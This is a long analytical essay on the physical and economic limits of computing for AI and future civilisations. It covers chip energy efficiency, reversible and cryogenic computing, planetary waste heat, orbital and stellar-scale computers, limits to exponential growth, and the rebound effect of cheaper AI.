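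To estimate where all this ends, they add the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Plausible range at the limit | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch a transistor | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7×10^-19 J |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| c, capacitance of a metre of wire | 2×10^-11 to 2×10^-10 F | 6×10^-11 F |
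| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, transistors and wires each use about 5×10^-17 joules per operation, so one joule powers roughly 10^16 operations. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges. Their typical result was lower, at 4.7×10^15 operations per joule, because in many combinations either the transistors or the wires use far more than the middle value. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in each direction.

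They then divide by 16 to convert from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, since each doubling of the numbers' length quadruples the parts a simple multiplier needs. That gives 2.9×10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4×10^12. They conclude that CMOS has a 50% chance of ceasing to improve before it gains another factor of 200. In a shorter account, Ho and colleagues put the remaining improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold.

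The estimated room for improvement depends on how operations on numbers of different lengths are converted. On Nvidia's chips, halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles the speed. Not counting skipped multiplications, the B200 does about 2.3×10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 130-fold improvement, and about 9×10^12 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 500-fold improvement. Both figures are within the estimate's uncertainty, so a few hundredfold is a reasonable guess.

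At 2.9×10^14 FLOP per joule, a brain emulation that needed 10^16 FLOP/s would draw about 35 watts. Eight billion of them would draw 280 gigawatts, between 1 and 2% of humanity's current rate of energy use. If emulations really needed so few operations, they could run on this little power without exotic hardware.

### How quickly efficiency is rising

Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and have grown more slowly since then. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the efficiency of the most efficient AI chips has doubled about every two years. If CMOS had room for a 207-fold improvement in 2023, it would reach that limit in 16 years at this rate, or by about 2039. At the 1.25× a year that Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers imply, it would reach the limit in about 2047.

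The slower rate may be closer to the truth, judging by recent chips. Nvidia's R200, which entered volume production in 2026, does about 2.5×10^13 4-bit operations per joule at its peak. Nvidia's rating for the older B200 works out to 1.8×10^13, so peak efficiency has risen by about 40% in two years. Efficiency on real workloads may have risen more, because the R200's memory is nearly three times as fast. Sharma lists 4×10^13 for the B200, but that is about twice Nvidia's rating for a single chip.

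IBM announced a new manufacturing process in June 2026 that could reach the market within five years, but reports of its benefits conflict. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports up to 70% greater energy efficiency than IBM's previous process, from 2021, while *'This is the next jump in technology'* (Greene, 2026) reports that the new process uses 70% less energy. The first figure would make chips 1.7 times as efficient and the second 3.3 times. Spread over five years, these are gains of 11% and 27% a year. Even with the larger gain, chips would also need better designs or shorter numbers to keep up with Rahman's trend.

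AI could speed this up, since chip design is largely mental work. If AI-led research found the whole 200-fold improvement in five years, the efficiency of new chips would grow by 2.9× a year. With power for computing doubling every year as well, physical compute could grow nearly sixfold a year. That growth would be brief, because after five years CMOS would have little room left to improve. The gains would also reach the world's stock of chips only as fast as factories could replace old ones.

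### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could use less energy per operation than the limit. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has erased the information that would tell you which. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if you can always recover the input from the output.

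The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Passing all three bits through the gate again restores their original values. Engineers can build any logic circuit from Toffoli gates and a supply of bits preset to 0 or 1.

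The extra outputs pile up, and Landauer thought they would fill the memory and make such a machine useless. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns all its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. The simplest version takes twice as long because half of its operations only undo the other half. A civilisation that switched to such machines could double its physical compute without doing any more useful work.

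Even a reversible computer must erase some bits. Sandberg (1999) explains in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that correcting an error is irreversible, because it turns several possible faulty states into one correct state. Each corrected bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. High energy barriers can make errors extremely rare, and they waste little energy in a reversible machine because it gets the energy back. A computer that takes in unpredictable data from outside must also eventually erase old data or keep adding memory. So a reversible machine needs some energy to keep running, but the amount depends on its errors and inputs and could be tiny per operation.

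Saving energy in practice also requires moving electric charge gently. Instead of connecting each capacitor suddenly to a fixed voltage, an adiabatic circuit raises the voltage slowly and then draws the charge back into the power supply. If R is the resistance of the path and the voltage rises over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is

energy lost = (RC/t) × CV²

An ordinary circuit loses 50% of CV² when it charges a capacitor, but this circuit loses only 1% when the charging time t is 100 times RC. Running it ten times more slowly cuts that loss tenfold. But leakage wastes more energy the longer each step takes, so every circuit has a most efficient speed.

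Reversible logic could save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit, which is a million times smaller than today's switching losses. Thornton argues that an adiabatic circuit can return its charge only if it also undoes the computation. If it erases the bit instead, it loses the full switching energy, not just kT ln 2.

The slowness of reversible computing is a serious drawback for AI companies. Two chips that each run at half speed can do the same work as one full-speed chip, using half the energy if each operation takes half as much. But Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Buying ten times as many chips, each ten times slower, would cost another $270,000 to save less than $3,000. Reversible computing makes economic sense if chips become very cheap, as they could in an economy where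 robots build them, or if power and cooling are so scarce that nobody can buy more of them.

### Reversible chips so far

Vaire Computing, a start-up in London, has come closest to a practical chip. *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) reported in May 2025 that Vaire's first tests showed a 50% energy saving. According to eeNews Europe, that figure is for the resonator, the circuit that supplies the charge and takes it back, and Vaire had kept the logic on the chip simple. When Vaire tested the whole chip, called Ice River, in August, it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). A 30% saving equals about a year of normal progress in AI chips. The result matters mainly because Vaire had put reversible logic and the energy-recycling power supply on the same chip,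 which it says nobody had done before.

Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) report a larger saving in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. Their chip, which has 16 artificial neurons and sorts tiny black-and-white images of arrows by direction, used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. However, they simulated the conventional design and measured only the supply that powers the synapses. The chip also runs at one megahertz, about 1,800 times slower than an H100. It shows that energy recovery works for the main operation in neural networks, but gives little idea of how much of the saving would remain at useful speeds.

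*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none of the programmes produced anything large enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the inductors that store the recovered energy, which lose too much of it at high speed, and proposes superconducting ones that hold more energy in less space. He calculates that a small chip for controlling a quantum computer would need only one layer of these inductors, while a chip like the B200 would need hundreds.

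Engineers also lack software for designing such circuits, and most adiabatic designers still lay them out by hand. Thornton's RENESIS, released in August 2026, converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and chooses between versions by their estimated energy use. He expects reversible circuits to suit repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors. Much of AI consists of repetitive multiplication, so they may still be useful there, but nothing built so far suggests that reversible chips will make a noticeable difference to the world's computing in the next few years.

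### Colder computers

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes 2.9×10^-23 joules, so a joule could erase a hundred times as many bits as at room temperature.

On Earth, refrigeration cancels this gain. To pump heat Q out of a computer at temperature T_cold into surroundings at T_warm, even a perfect refrigerator needs

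work = Q × (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold

Adding this work to Q gives a total of Q × T_warm/T_cold. If the computer erases one bit at the limit, Q is k × T_cold × ln 2, so the total is

k × T_warm × ln 2

which is exactly the cost of erasing the bit at the warmer temperature. Real refrigerators are less efficient, so the cold computer would use more energy overall.

Cooling can still help present chips, because they operate far above Landauer's limit. Transistors switch off more sharply in the cold, so they can run at lower voltages. DeBenedictis considers a drop from 1.0 to 0.4 volts, which would reduce switching energy, proportional to CV², by a factor of 6.25. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, a perfect refrigerator would multiply energy use by 3.9, leaving a net reduction by a factor of 1.6. At 4 kelvin it would multiply energy use by 75, resulting in a net twelvefold increase.

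The American defence research agency DARPA is aiming for 25 times more performance per watt from chips at 77 kelvin. If that target leaves out the energy used for refrigeration, a perfect refrigerator would reduce the gain to about 6.4 times, and one needing three times as much work would reduce it to about 2.6 times. Either gain would still be useful, but small compared with the few hundredfold improvement that may remain in ordinary designs.

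A computer in deep space could shed heat without a refrigerator, but cold surfaces radiate very slowly. Running at 30 kelvin instead of 300 would let the computer erase ten times as many bits per joule, but it would need 10,000 times the radiator area to shed the same amount of heat.

### The outer limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics would limit even a computer that wasted no energy. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10^-34 joule-seconds. The computer has to contain this energy but doesn't have to turn it into heat.

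The physicist Seth Lloyd used this in 2000 to calculate the most that one kilogram of matter could compute. A kilogram converted entirely into energy (E = mc²) yields 9×10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4×10^50 changes of state a second. Sandberg gives the formula 2E/h for passing through a long series of different states, and this lowers the figure to 2.7×10^50. Hans Bremermann had used a simpler argument in 1962 to obtain a similar limit of about 1.4×10^50 bits a second per kilogram.

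Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that an object can't hold more information than a certain amount proportional to its energy and its radius. For a mass M in kilograms and a radius R in metres, it is

2.6×10^43 × M × R bits

A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre could hold at most 1.6×10^42 bits. Counting the states the energy could be in gives a tighter limit. If the whole kilogram became light trapped inside the litre, it could store 2.13×10^31 bits. Lloyd's computer would then be hundreds of millions of degrees hot, and nobody knows how to build or control one.

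Machines made of ordinary matter reach other limits much earlier. Sandberg notes that switching a molecular computer more than about 10^15 times a second would involve enough energy to break its chemical bonds. Molecular memory might hold about 5×10^24 bits in a litre, several million times less than Lloyd's computer. Heat is a problem even sooner. A molecular machine that held only 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre and erased each one 10^15 times a second would give off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

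Today's chips are so far from the quantum speed limit that it has no effect on them. A transistor that switches 1.83 billion times a second must contain at least 3×10^-25 joules, about a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The quantum speed limit doesn't constrain a whole civilisation either. If the world's AI computing tripled every year from its level in mid-2026, it would take about 58 years to reach the operations per second that Lloyd's limit allows for one kilogram of matter. About ten years before that, ordinary computers working at Landauer's limit would need the Sun's entire output.

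## How much power and heat a civilisation could handle

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, however many operations it performs per joule. The Earth as a whole can lose that heat only by radiating it into space.

### Waste heat on Earth

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much a planet warms when its inhabitants release heat of their own. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people add Q watts per square metre, the temperature therefore rises from T to

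T × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

All human energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have put into the air. AI's tens of gigawatts add roughly 0.0001, which has almost no effect on the planet's temperature. AI's waste heat is a local problem today, since a one-gigawatt site covering four square kilometres gives off more heat per square metre than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

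If a civilisation used 10^16 watts, 500 times as much as at present, and got it all from nuclear reactors or other non-solar sources, it would release about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The warming would be 5.1 K if T is the 255 K at which the Earth radiates to space, and 5.8 K if T is the average surface temperature of 288 K.

Neither figure includes climate feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the Earth by about 3 K. At that rate, 20 watts per square metre would cause about 15 K of warming. This extrapolation is rough, but the true figure is probably well above 6 K.

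Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. Ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of about 6 K might be enough to cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42 K, a planet like ours could start losing its oceans to space. By their formula, non-solar power use would cause these rises at about 10^16 and 9×10^16 watts. They find that energy use growing by 1% a year would make a planet uninhabitable in under 1,000 years. If power use doubled every year, as it might in an industrial explosion, humanity would pass the first level in nine years and the second in 12.

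If fusion worked, waste heat would limit energy use before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release 1.6×10^31 joules, enough to supply 10^16 watts for 50 million years. They also calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But this calculation applies the 15% rate to all energy use from the start, and only data centres have been growing that fast. If data centres alone grew at 15%, from 47 gigawatts in 2024, the surface would take about 107 years to reach boiling point.

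Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, warn that heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. Their essay states the worry clearly, but it contains no measurements and gives no value for the planetary limit in its equations. A warmer planet radiates more heat, about 3.3 watts per square metre for each extra kelvin before feedbacks, so there is no maximum capacity of the kind they say the Earth has nearly reached. Their fear of an abrupt shift in the climate is reasonable, but greenhouse gases are far more likely to cause one than computers are.

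Waste heat would become a serious concern at roughly 7×10^14 watts, more than 30 times present energy use. Based on the carbon dioxide figures, that much heat would eventually warm the planet by one kelvin. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the same power would support 7×10^26 FLOP/s, which the world's stock of AI computing would reach in about eight years if it kept tripling every year from its mid-2026 level. Reaching the same power use would take 13 years with chips at the estimated efficiency limit of CMOS, and 24 years with chips at the ceiling based on Landauer's limit.

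The amount of computing each mind needs matters just as much. On present hardware, eight billion uploads would warm the Earth by about 0.1 K if each needed 10^16 FLOP/s, and by about 12 K if each needed 10^18 FLOP/s.

### Why solar power is different

Running computers on solar panels adds little heat to the planet, because most of the sunlight that falls on the panels would have heated the ground anyway. The panels turn some of that sunlight into electricity, and the computers turn the electricity into heat.

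Zhu and Zhu therefore call solar power thermodynamically safe, but this isn't quite right, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover. If the surface used to reflect a fraction A of the sunlight and the panels reflect a smaller fraction A_s, Balbi and Lingam show that the extra heat is

extra heat = power × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s)

The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. Perfectly black panels that turned all the light they absorbed into electricity would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Getting 10^16 watts this way would warm the planet by a little under 2 K, instead of nearly 6 K.

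Real panels do worse. Suppose they turn a fifth of the light they absorb into electricity, reflect 10%, and cover pale desert that reflected 30%. Of every 100 watts of sunlight, the desert absorbed 70 and the panels absorb 90, so they add 20 watts of heat for 18 watts of electricity. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 54 watts of heat to supply the same 18 watts, so the panels still add much less heat. On dark ocean, which reflects only about 6%, they would cool the planet slightly.

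Room for the panels would run out before this heat became dangerous. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre, of which these panels would supply about 33. They would have to cover twice the Earth's land area to supply 10^16 watts.

Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would avoid the shortage of land, but it would bring back the heat problem, because that energy would otherwise miss the Earth. A civilisation could also put up sunshades, one of the large engineering projects Balbi and Lingam mention. Blocking about 8% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would offset 10^16 watts of waste heat, but crops and solar panels would get less light.

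### Ceilings for a planet, a star and a galaxy

Sharma calculates how much computing a civilisation could do with all the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy, the three levels of a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. The table adds the result for the Landauer-based ceiling of 3×10^19 FLOP per joule. The last column shows how long a stock that tripled every year from mid-2026 would take to reach the lower figure.

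| Power source | Watts | FLOP/s at 10^12 per joule | FLOP/s at 3×10^19 per joule | Years of tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2×10^13 | 2×10^25 | 6×10^32 | 5 |
| Planet | 10^16 | 10^28 | 3×10^35 | 11 |
| Star | 3.8×10^26 | 3.8×10^38 | 10^46 | 33 |
| Galaxy | 4×10^37 | 4×10^49 | 10^57 | 56 |

Improving efficiency 30-million-fold would delay each date by only 16 years. The date in the last row is impossible because our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

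Other estimates for the Earth differ by a factor of 100 or more. Erdil and Besiroglu say that physical limits seem to allow 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth, or 3×10^32 FLOP/s. Davidson and colleagues don't give a total, but their factors imply one. Their starting share of electricity for AI works out to 3 to 10 gigawatts. Multiplying that by 100 for a larger share and by 3,000 for more solar power gives 1 to 3×10^15 watts. At 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, that is 3 to 9×10^34 FLOP/s, or 1 to 3×10^42 FLOP a year.

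Erdil and Besiroglu don't explain where 10^40 comes from, but they may have derived it from the sunlight reaching the Earth and the efficiency limit of chips. They give the sunlight as 4.4×10^16 watts, and in their work with Ho they put the typical limit for CMOS chips at 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Together, these figures give 6.5×10^39 operations a year. If so, they allow AI at least 15 times as much power as Davidson and colleagues do, but assume chips about 6,000 times less efficient.

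Neither power figure is quite right. The sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere is 1.7×10^17 watts, four times what Erdil and Besiroglu say. The 3,000-fold increase in energy capture amounts to 6×10^16 watts, about two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the ground, which would leave little for plants. These corrections matter less than whether computers can get close to Landauer's limit. A stock of computing power that kept tripling would reach the lower estimate about 20 years from mid-2026 and the higher one only four to six years later.

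### Computers in orbit

In early 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch a constellation of orbital data centres. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), by Nachtrieb and Smith, gives the proposed size as up to one million satellites, powered by the nearly constant sunlight in space. It also reports that the application mentions the transition towards using the full power of a star. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would also benefit from moving industry into space.

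A million satellites, each running 100 kilowatts of chips, would use 100 gigawatts. That is several times what AI uses now, but the Sun gives off 4×10^15 times as much power as the satellites would use.

A satellite has to radiate all its heat, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. At 300 K, a thin radiator gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A gigawatt of computing would need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, or a little more to offset the heat absorbed from the Earth and the Sun. Running the radiators at 350 K would cut the area by nearly half.

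The radiators for a gigawatt of orbital computing would be smaller than the solar panels, which would need to cover 2.9 square kilometres if they turned a quarter of the sunlight in space into electricity. Zhu and Zhu emphasise the radiators, which they say would span several square kilometres. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) argues that inefficient radiation and launch costs stop orbital computing from scaling up enough to relieve the Earth's heat. The comparison with solar panels suggests that cooling, at least, is no harder to scale up than power.

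Launches also heat the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu point out that a satellite has to run long enough to make up for this. If a rocket burns ten kilograms of methane for each kilogram it puts into orbit, it releases about 500 million joules per kilogram launched. A satellite that runs 100 watts of chips per kilogram would keep that much heat off the Earth in about two months. At 10 watts per kilogram it would take 19 months, and heat from manufacturing would lengthen both times. A satellite that lasted five years would still easily make up for this heat.

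Waste heat is a poor reason to build these satellites now, because running 100 gigawatts of chips on the ground would add only 0.0002 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Nachtrieb and Smith also mention overloaded power grids and the water that data centres use, which are more practical reasons. Heat would become a good reason to move computing into space if it needed hundreds of times as much power as humanity uses today.

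### Computing around a star

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A rigid shell would be unstable, so most later proposals use a swarm of separate satellites. Sandberg describes one, which he calls Uranos, at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

A complete swarm at this distance would settle at 395 K, or 122 °C, which is too hot for ordinary chips. At 1.7 times the distance, it would settle at room temperature. Sandberg estimates that the solar system contains 1.7×10^26 kilograms of usable material outside the Sun. If built into molecular computers, this material could store up to 10^52 bits and perform 10^51 operations a second.

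If the swarm turned 30% of the Sun's output into useful work, Landauer's limit would let it erase far fewer bits than that, about 3×10^46 a second. (Sandberg's figure is a quarter of this, because he takes 30% of 4×10^26 watts to be 3×10^25 rather than 1.2×10^26.) The swarm would therefore have to perform about 30,000 operations for each bit it erased, which only reversible computing would allow.

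Another of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, kept at 4 K. It could perform up to 10^49 operations a second. But it could radiate only 10^10 watts, about the output of ten large power stations, so it could erase only 2.6×10^32 bits a second. Uranos could erase about 10^14 times as many.

A large solid computer has trouble getting rid of heat because its volume grows faster than its surface area as it gets bigger. If a spherical computer produces P watts of heat per cubic metre and its surface can't exceed 600 K, its radius can be at most 22/P kilometres. A human body produces about 1,400 watts per cubic metre. At that rate, the computer's radius could be only 16 metres, unless pipes carried the heat to radiators outside.

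Some proposals reuse the heat by surrounding one swarm with another. The inner swarm absorbs sunlight, computes, and gives off heat at a lower temperature. The next swarm out runs on this heat and gives it off at a lower temperature still, and so on. People call this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

How much a second swarm would help depends on the computers. Suppose both swarms are ideal heat engines, with the inner one at 395 K and the outer one at 100 K. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 K, so the inner swarm can turn 93% of the Sun's output into work. That work ends up as heat, so the inner swarm gives off as much energy as it absorbs, and the outer swarm can turn 75% of that into work. Computers that got a fixed number of operations from each joule could do 80% more computing with two swarms than with one, but the outer swarm would need about 240 times the area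 of the inner one.

With computers at Landauer's limit, the gain disappears. If L is the star's power, a swarm that receives heat at temperature T_in and gives it off at T_out can erase at most

(L / (k ln 2)) × (1/T_out − 1/T_in)

bits a second. When you add up a series of swarms, each one's T_out is the next one's T_in, so everything in between cancels. Only the star's temperature and the outermost swarm's temperature remain. A single swarm at 100 K could erase exactly as many bits as the pair, without the inner one.

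A civilisation could also use a brighter star. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a proposal by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues to build a cloud of computers around a star near the end of its life. Such stars give off winds full of carbon-rich dust, which could supply material for the computers and move them into position. The article gives the cloud's best size as 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun and its temperature as 150 to 200 K. The cloud could process up to 3×10^50 bits a second with about the mass of the Earth. But the wind would keep blowing it away, so its owners would have to rebuild it every 300 years, and the star would stay in this phase for only about 10,000 years.

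### How far apart the parts of a mind can be

Spreading computers out makes them easier to cool, but signals between them take longer. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience this as nearly 12 hours.

Sandberg notes that a human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. He concludes that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. At a million times normal speed, it would have to fit into about 30 metres.

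This conflicts with the need to lose heat. If the mind needs 10^16 FLOP/s at normal speed, it would need 10^22 FLOP/s at a million times that speed. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, it would give off 10 gigawatts, and a ball 30 metres across would have to be at about 2,800 K to radiate that much. With chips at the CMOS limit, the power falls to about 34 megawatts and the temperature to 680 K, and circulating coolant could carry the heat to larger radiators. At the Landauer-based ceiling, the mind would use about 330 watts and be easy to cool. Very fast minds therefore depend on efficient hardware even if power is plentiful.

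Signal delays limit how closely distant computers can work together, but not how many operations a civilisation can perform or how many separate minds a swarm around the Sun could run. A signal between two parts of Uranos would take 11 minutes on average, or 21 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A program spread across the swarm would spend nearly all its time waiting for signals if its parts had to exchange results constantly.

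A large mind might cope by dividing itself up. Human brains do this to some extent, with fast local circuits handling most perception and movement while slower processes supervise. Sandberg suggests that bigger minds could add more levels, with the highest running very slowly. It isn't clear at what point such a mind would be better described as a society.

### Why exponential growth has to end

Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* extends current energy trends into the future. In about 300 years, humanity would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 911 years it would need the Sun's whole output. After 1,613 years, it would have used up all the energy in the solar system's mass. These times fit his trend for electricity use, which doubles every 19.3 years. Total energy use, which doubles every 44.8 years in his projection, would take roughly 600 years to reach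 the first level and 2,000 to reach the second.

Laughlin and colleagues expected that in about a century, computing alone would need as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. If AI's power use doubled every year from 50 gigawatts, it would reach that level in 21 years.

Other stars would provide more power, but a civilisation can't reach them faster than light. After t years of expanding in every direction, it fills at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The number of stars inside grows with t³, so the civilisation's power can't keep growing faster than t³. Sandberg similarly argues that memory can grow no faster than t⁴, because the Bekenstein bound on information depends on both mass and radius.

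If a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time t. Its continuous growth rate is 3/t, which is high at first but keeps falling, so it can't sustain growth of g a year beyond a radius of 3/g light years. For growth of 15% a year, this limit is 20 light years, and Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that a civilisation starting from present energy use would reach it in about 240 years. For 1% growth, the limit is 300 light years, and reaching it would take about 4,400 years.

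Tripling every year corresponds to a continuous rate of 1.1 per year, so the radius would be 2.7 light years, which is less than the 4.2 light years to the nearest star. Once computers stopped becoming more efficient, a civilisation could not sustain the present growth rate of computing by spreading to other stars, even if its ships travelled at the speed of light.

A civilisation could exceed the Sun's output by taking hydrogen out of the Sun and fusing it faster than the Sun does. That would allow a few more years of tripling before heat or the supply of fuel stopped it. Growth from reaching new stars would slow further after about 1,000 light years, because our galaxy is a fairly thin disc and the number of stars within reach would then grow with the square of time instead of the cube. A civilisation that had been expanding at the speed of light for 1,000 years could increase its power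 by at most 0.3% a year from new stars, which is much slower than world energy use grows today.

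## Whether a civilisation would use all the computing it could

A civilisation that could power far more computers would still have to choose to build them. In the formula f × P × η, that choice determines f, the share of power that goes to computing, and partly determines P, the civilisation's total power, because people build power stations only if they want the power.

### Which singularities need a lot of energy

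Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* goes through nine meanings of "singularity" and asks how much energy each would take.

| Meaning | Energy use |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Might rise, or fall if efficiency grew faster |
| Self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, superintelligence (three meanings) | Unclear |
| Prediction horizon | No connection with energy |
| Phase transition, such as people joining into a "global brain" | Perhaps a large amount once, perhaps nothing special |
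| Complexity disaster | Rises faster and faster until growth breaks down |
| Inflexion point, halfway through a civilisation's development | Might peak, or might keep growing for billions of years |
| Infinite progress | Physically impossible |

Of the possible outcomes, only the complexity disaster clearly implies high energy use. In models of this kind, growth runs into a shortage, an innovation overcomes it, and the next shortage arrives sooner. Even then, the society that emerged might be stable and trade mostly in knowledge.

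Change can accelerate without using more and more energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has argued that more complex systems use more power per kilogram, and that this figure tends to rise over time, but a system can also raise it by getting lighter. Because heat limits the size of a solid computer, doubling its power per kilogram halves its maximum radius, which cuts its maximum total power to a quarter. Sandberg imagines small, intense "detonations" that use up local resources and may or may not spread.

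Sandberg also describes a "quiet singularity", in which advanced thinking takes very little energy, either because it runs on reversible or quantum computers or because it only needs to manipulate high-level symbols. Software has a lot of room for improvement, which makes this believable. But if each thought took less energy, a civilisation might have many more thoughts. Sandberg himself guesses that life and intelligence will expand into every available niche and use its resources as intensively as possible.

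### Competition and the value of more computing

Hanson argues that employers would copy emulated workers until wages only just covered the cost of running them. More generally, competition can drive growth even if most people don't want it, as long as some do and nobody stops them. Suppose one group owns 1% of the world's computers and doubles its stock every year, while everyone else doubles theirs every two years. The first group will own more than half of the total in about 13 years.

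The same thing could happen in space. *The current era is the only chance of setting up game rules*, a forum post about a talk Sandberg gave in 2010, lists "burning cosmic commons" among the problems that spacefaring civilisations would have to solve together. The phrase comes from Hanson's paper on how settlers compete to colonise space. The settlers who spread fastest reach new resources first, so the frontier may end up belonging to people who burn those resources to keep moving.

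Chip owners have little reason to leave their chips idle, because on Ho and colleagues' figures a chip costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years. A civilisation that wanted to use less computing would therefore mainly have to build fewer chips.

However, competition favours whatever helps a group win, which might not be computing. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only half a percent of output, because factories need many other things. Rivals who cared only about growth would copy that mix. Groups would devote most of their power to computing only if extra thinking kept giving them an advantage, or if they valued the thinking itself.

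*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that almost any goal would give a civilisation a reason to want more computing. A civilisation that valued happiness could run more happy minds, and one that valued knowledge could process and store more information. Even actions valued for their own sake have to change something, and that change can be described as information processing. The argument seems right for goals with no upper limit, but a civilisation whose wants had a limit might stop before using all the computing it could.

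### What happens when computing gets cheaper

Making a service more efficient can increase the total resources it uses, because people buy more of it. Economists call this a rebound. Suppose the energy needed for one AI task falls by a factor of k, and the number of tasks people want rises by a factor of k^ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total energy use then changes by a factor of

k^(ε−1)

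If ε is above 1, total energy use rises. If it is below 1, the savings win.

AI has provided an unusually large test. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. If the AI-focused centres divided their electricity between training and running models much as before, they did at least 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind, which makes ε about 1.2. The main model providers reported three times as many active users, so each user accounted for about five times as much work.

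People have spent far more on AI even as the same quality of output has become far cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of at least nine each year, while the IEA says providers' revenue rose fivefold.

These figures don't measure ε properly, because AI also got better, and some of the new users would have come even if prices had stayed the same. Much of the growth also came from new kinds of work. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Generating video, reasoning at length and carrying out tasks as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. People may well want only a limited number of short answers to questions, but so far, cheaper computing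 has kept making new uses affordable.

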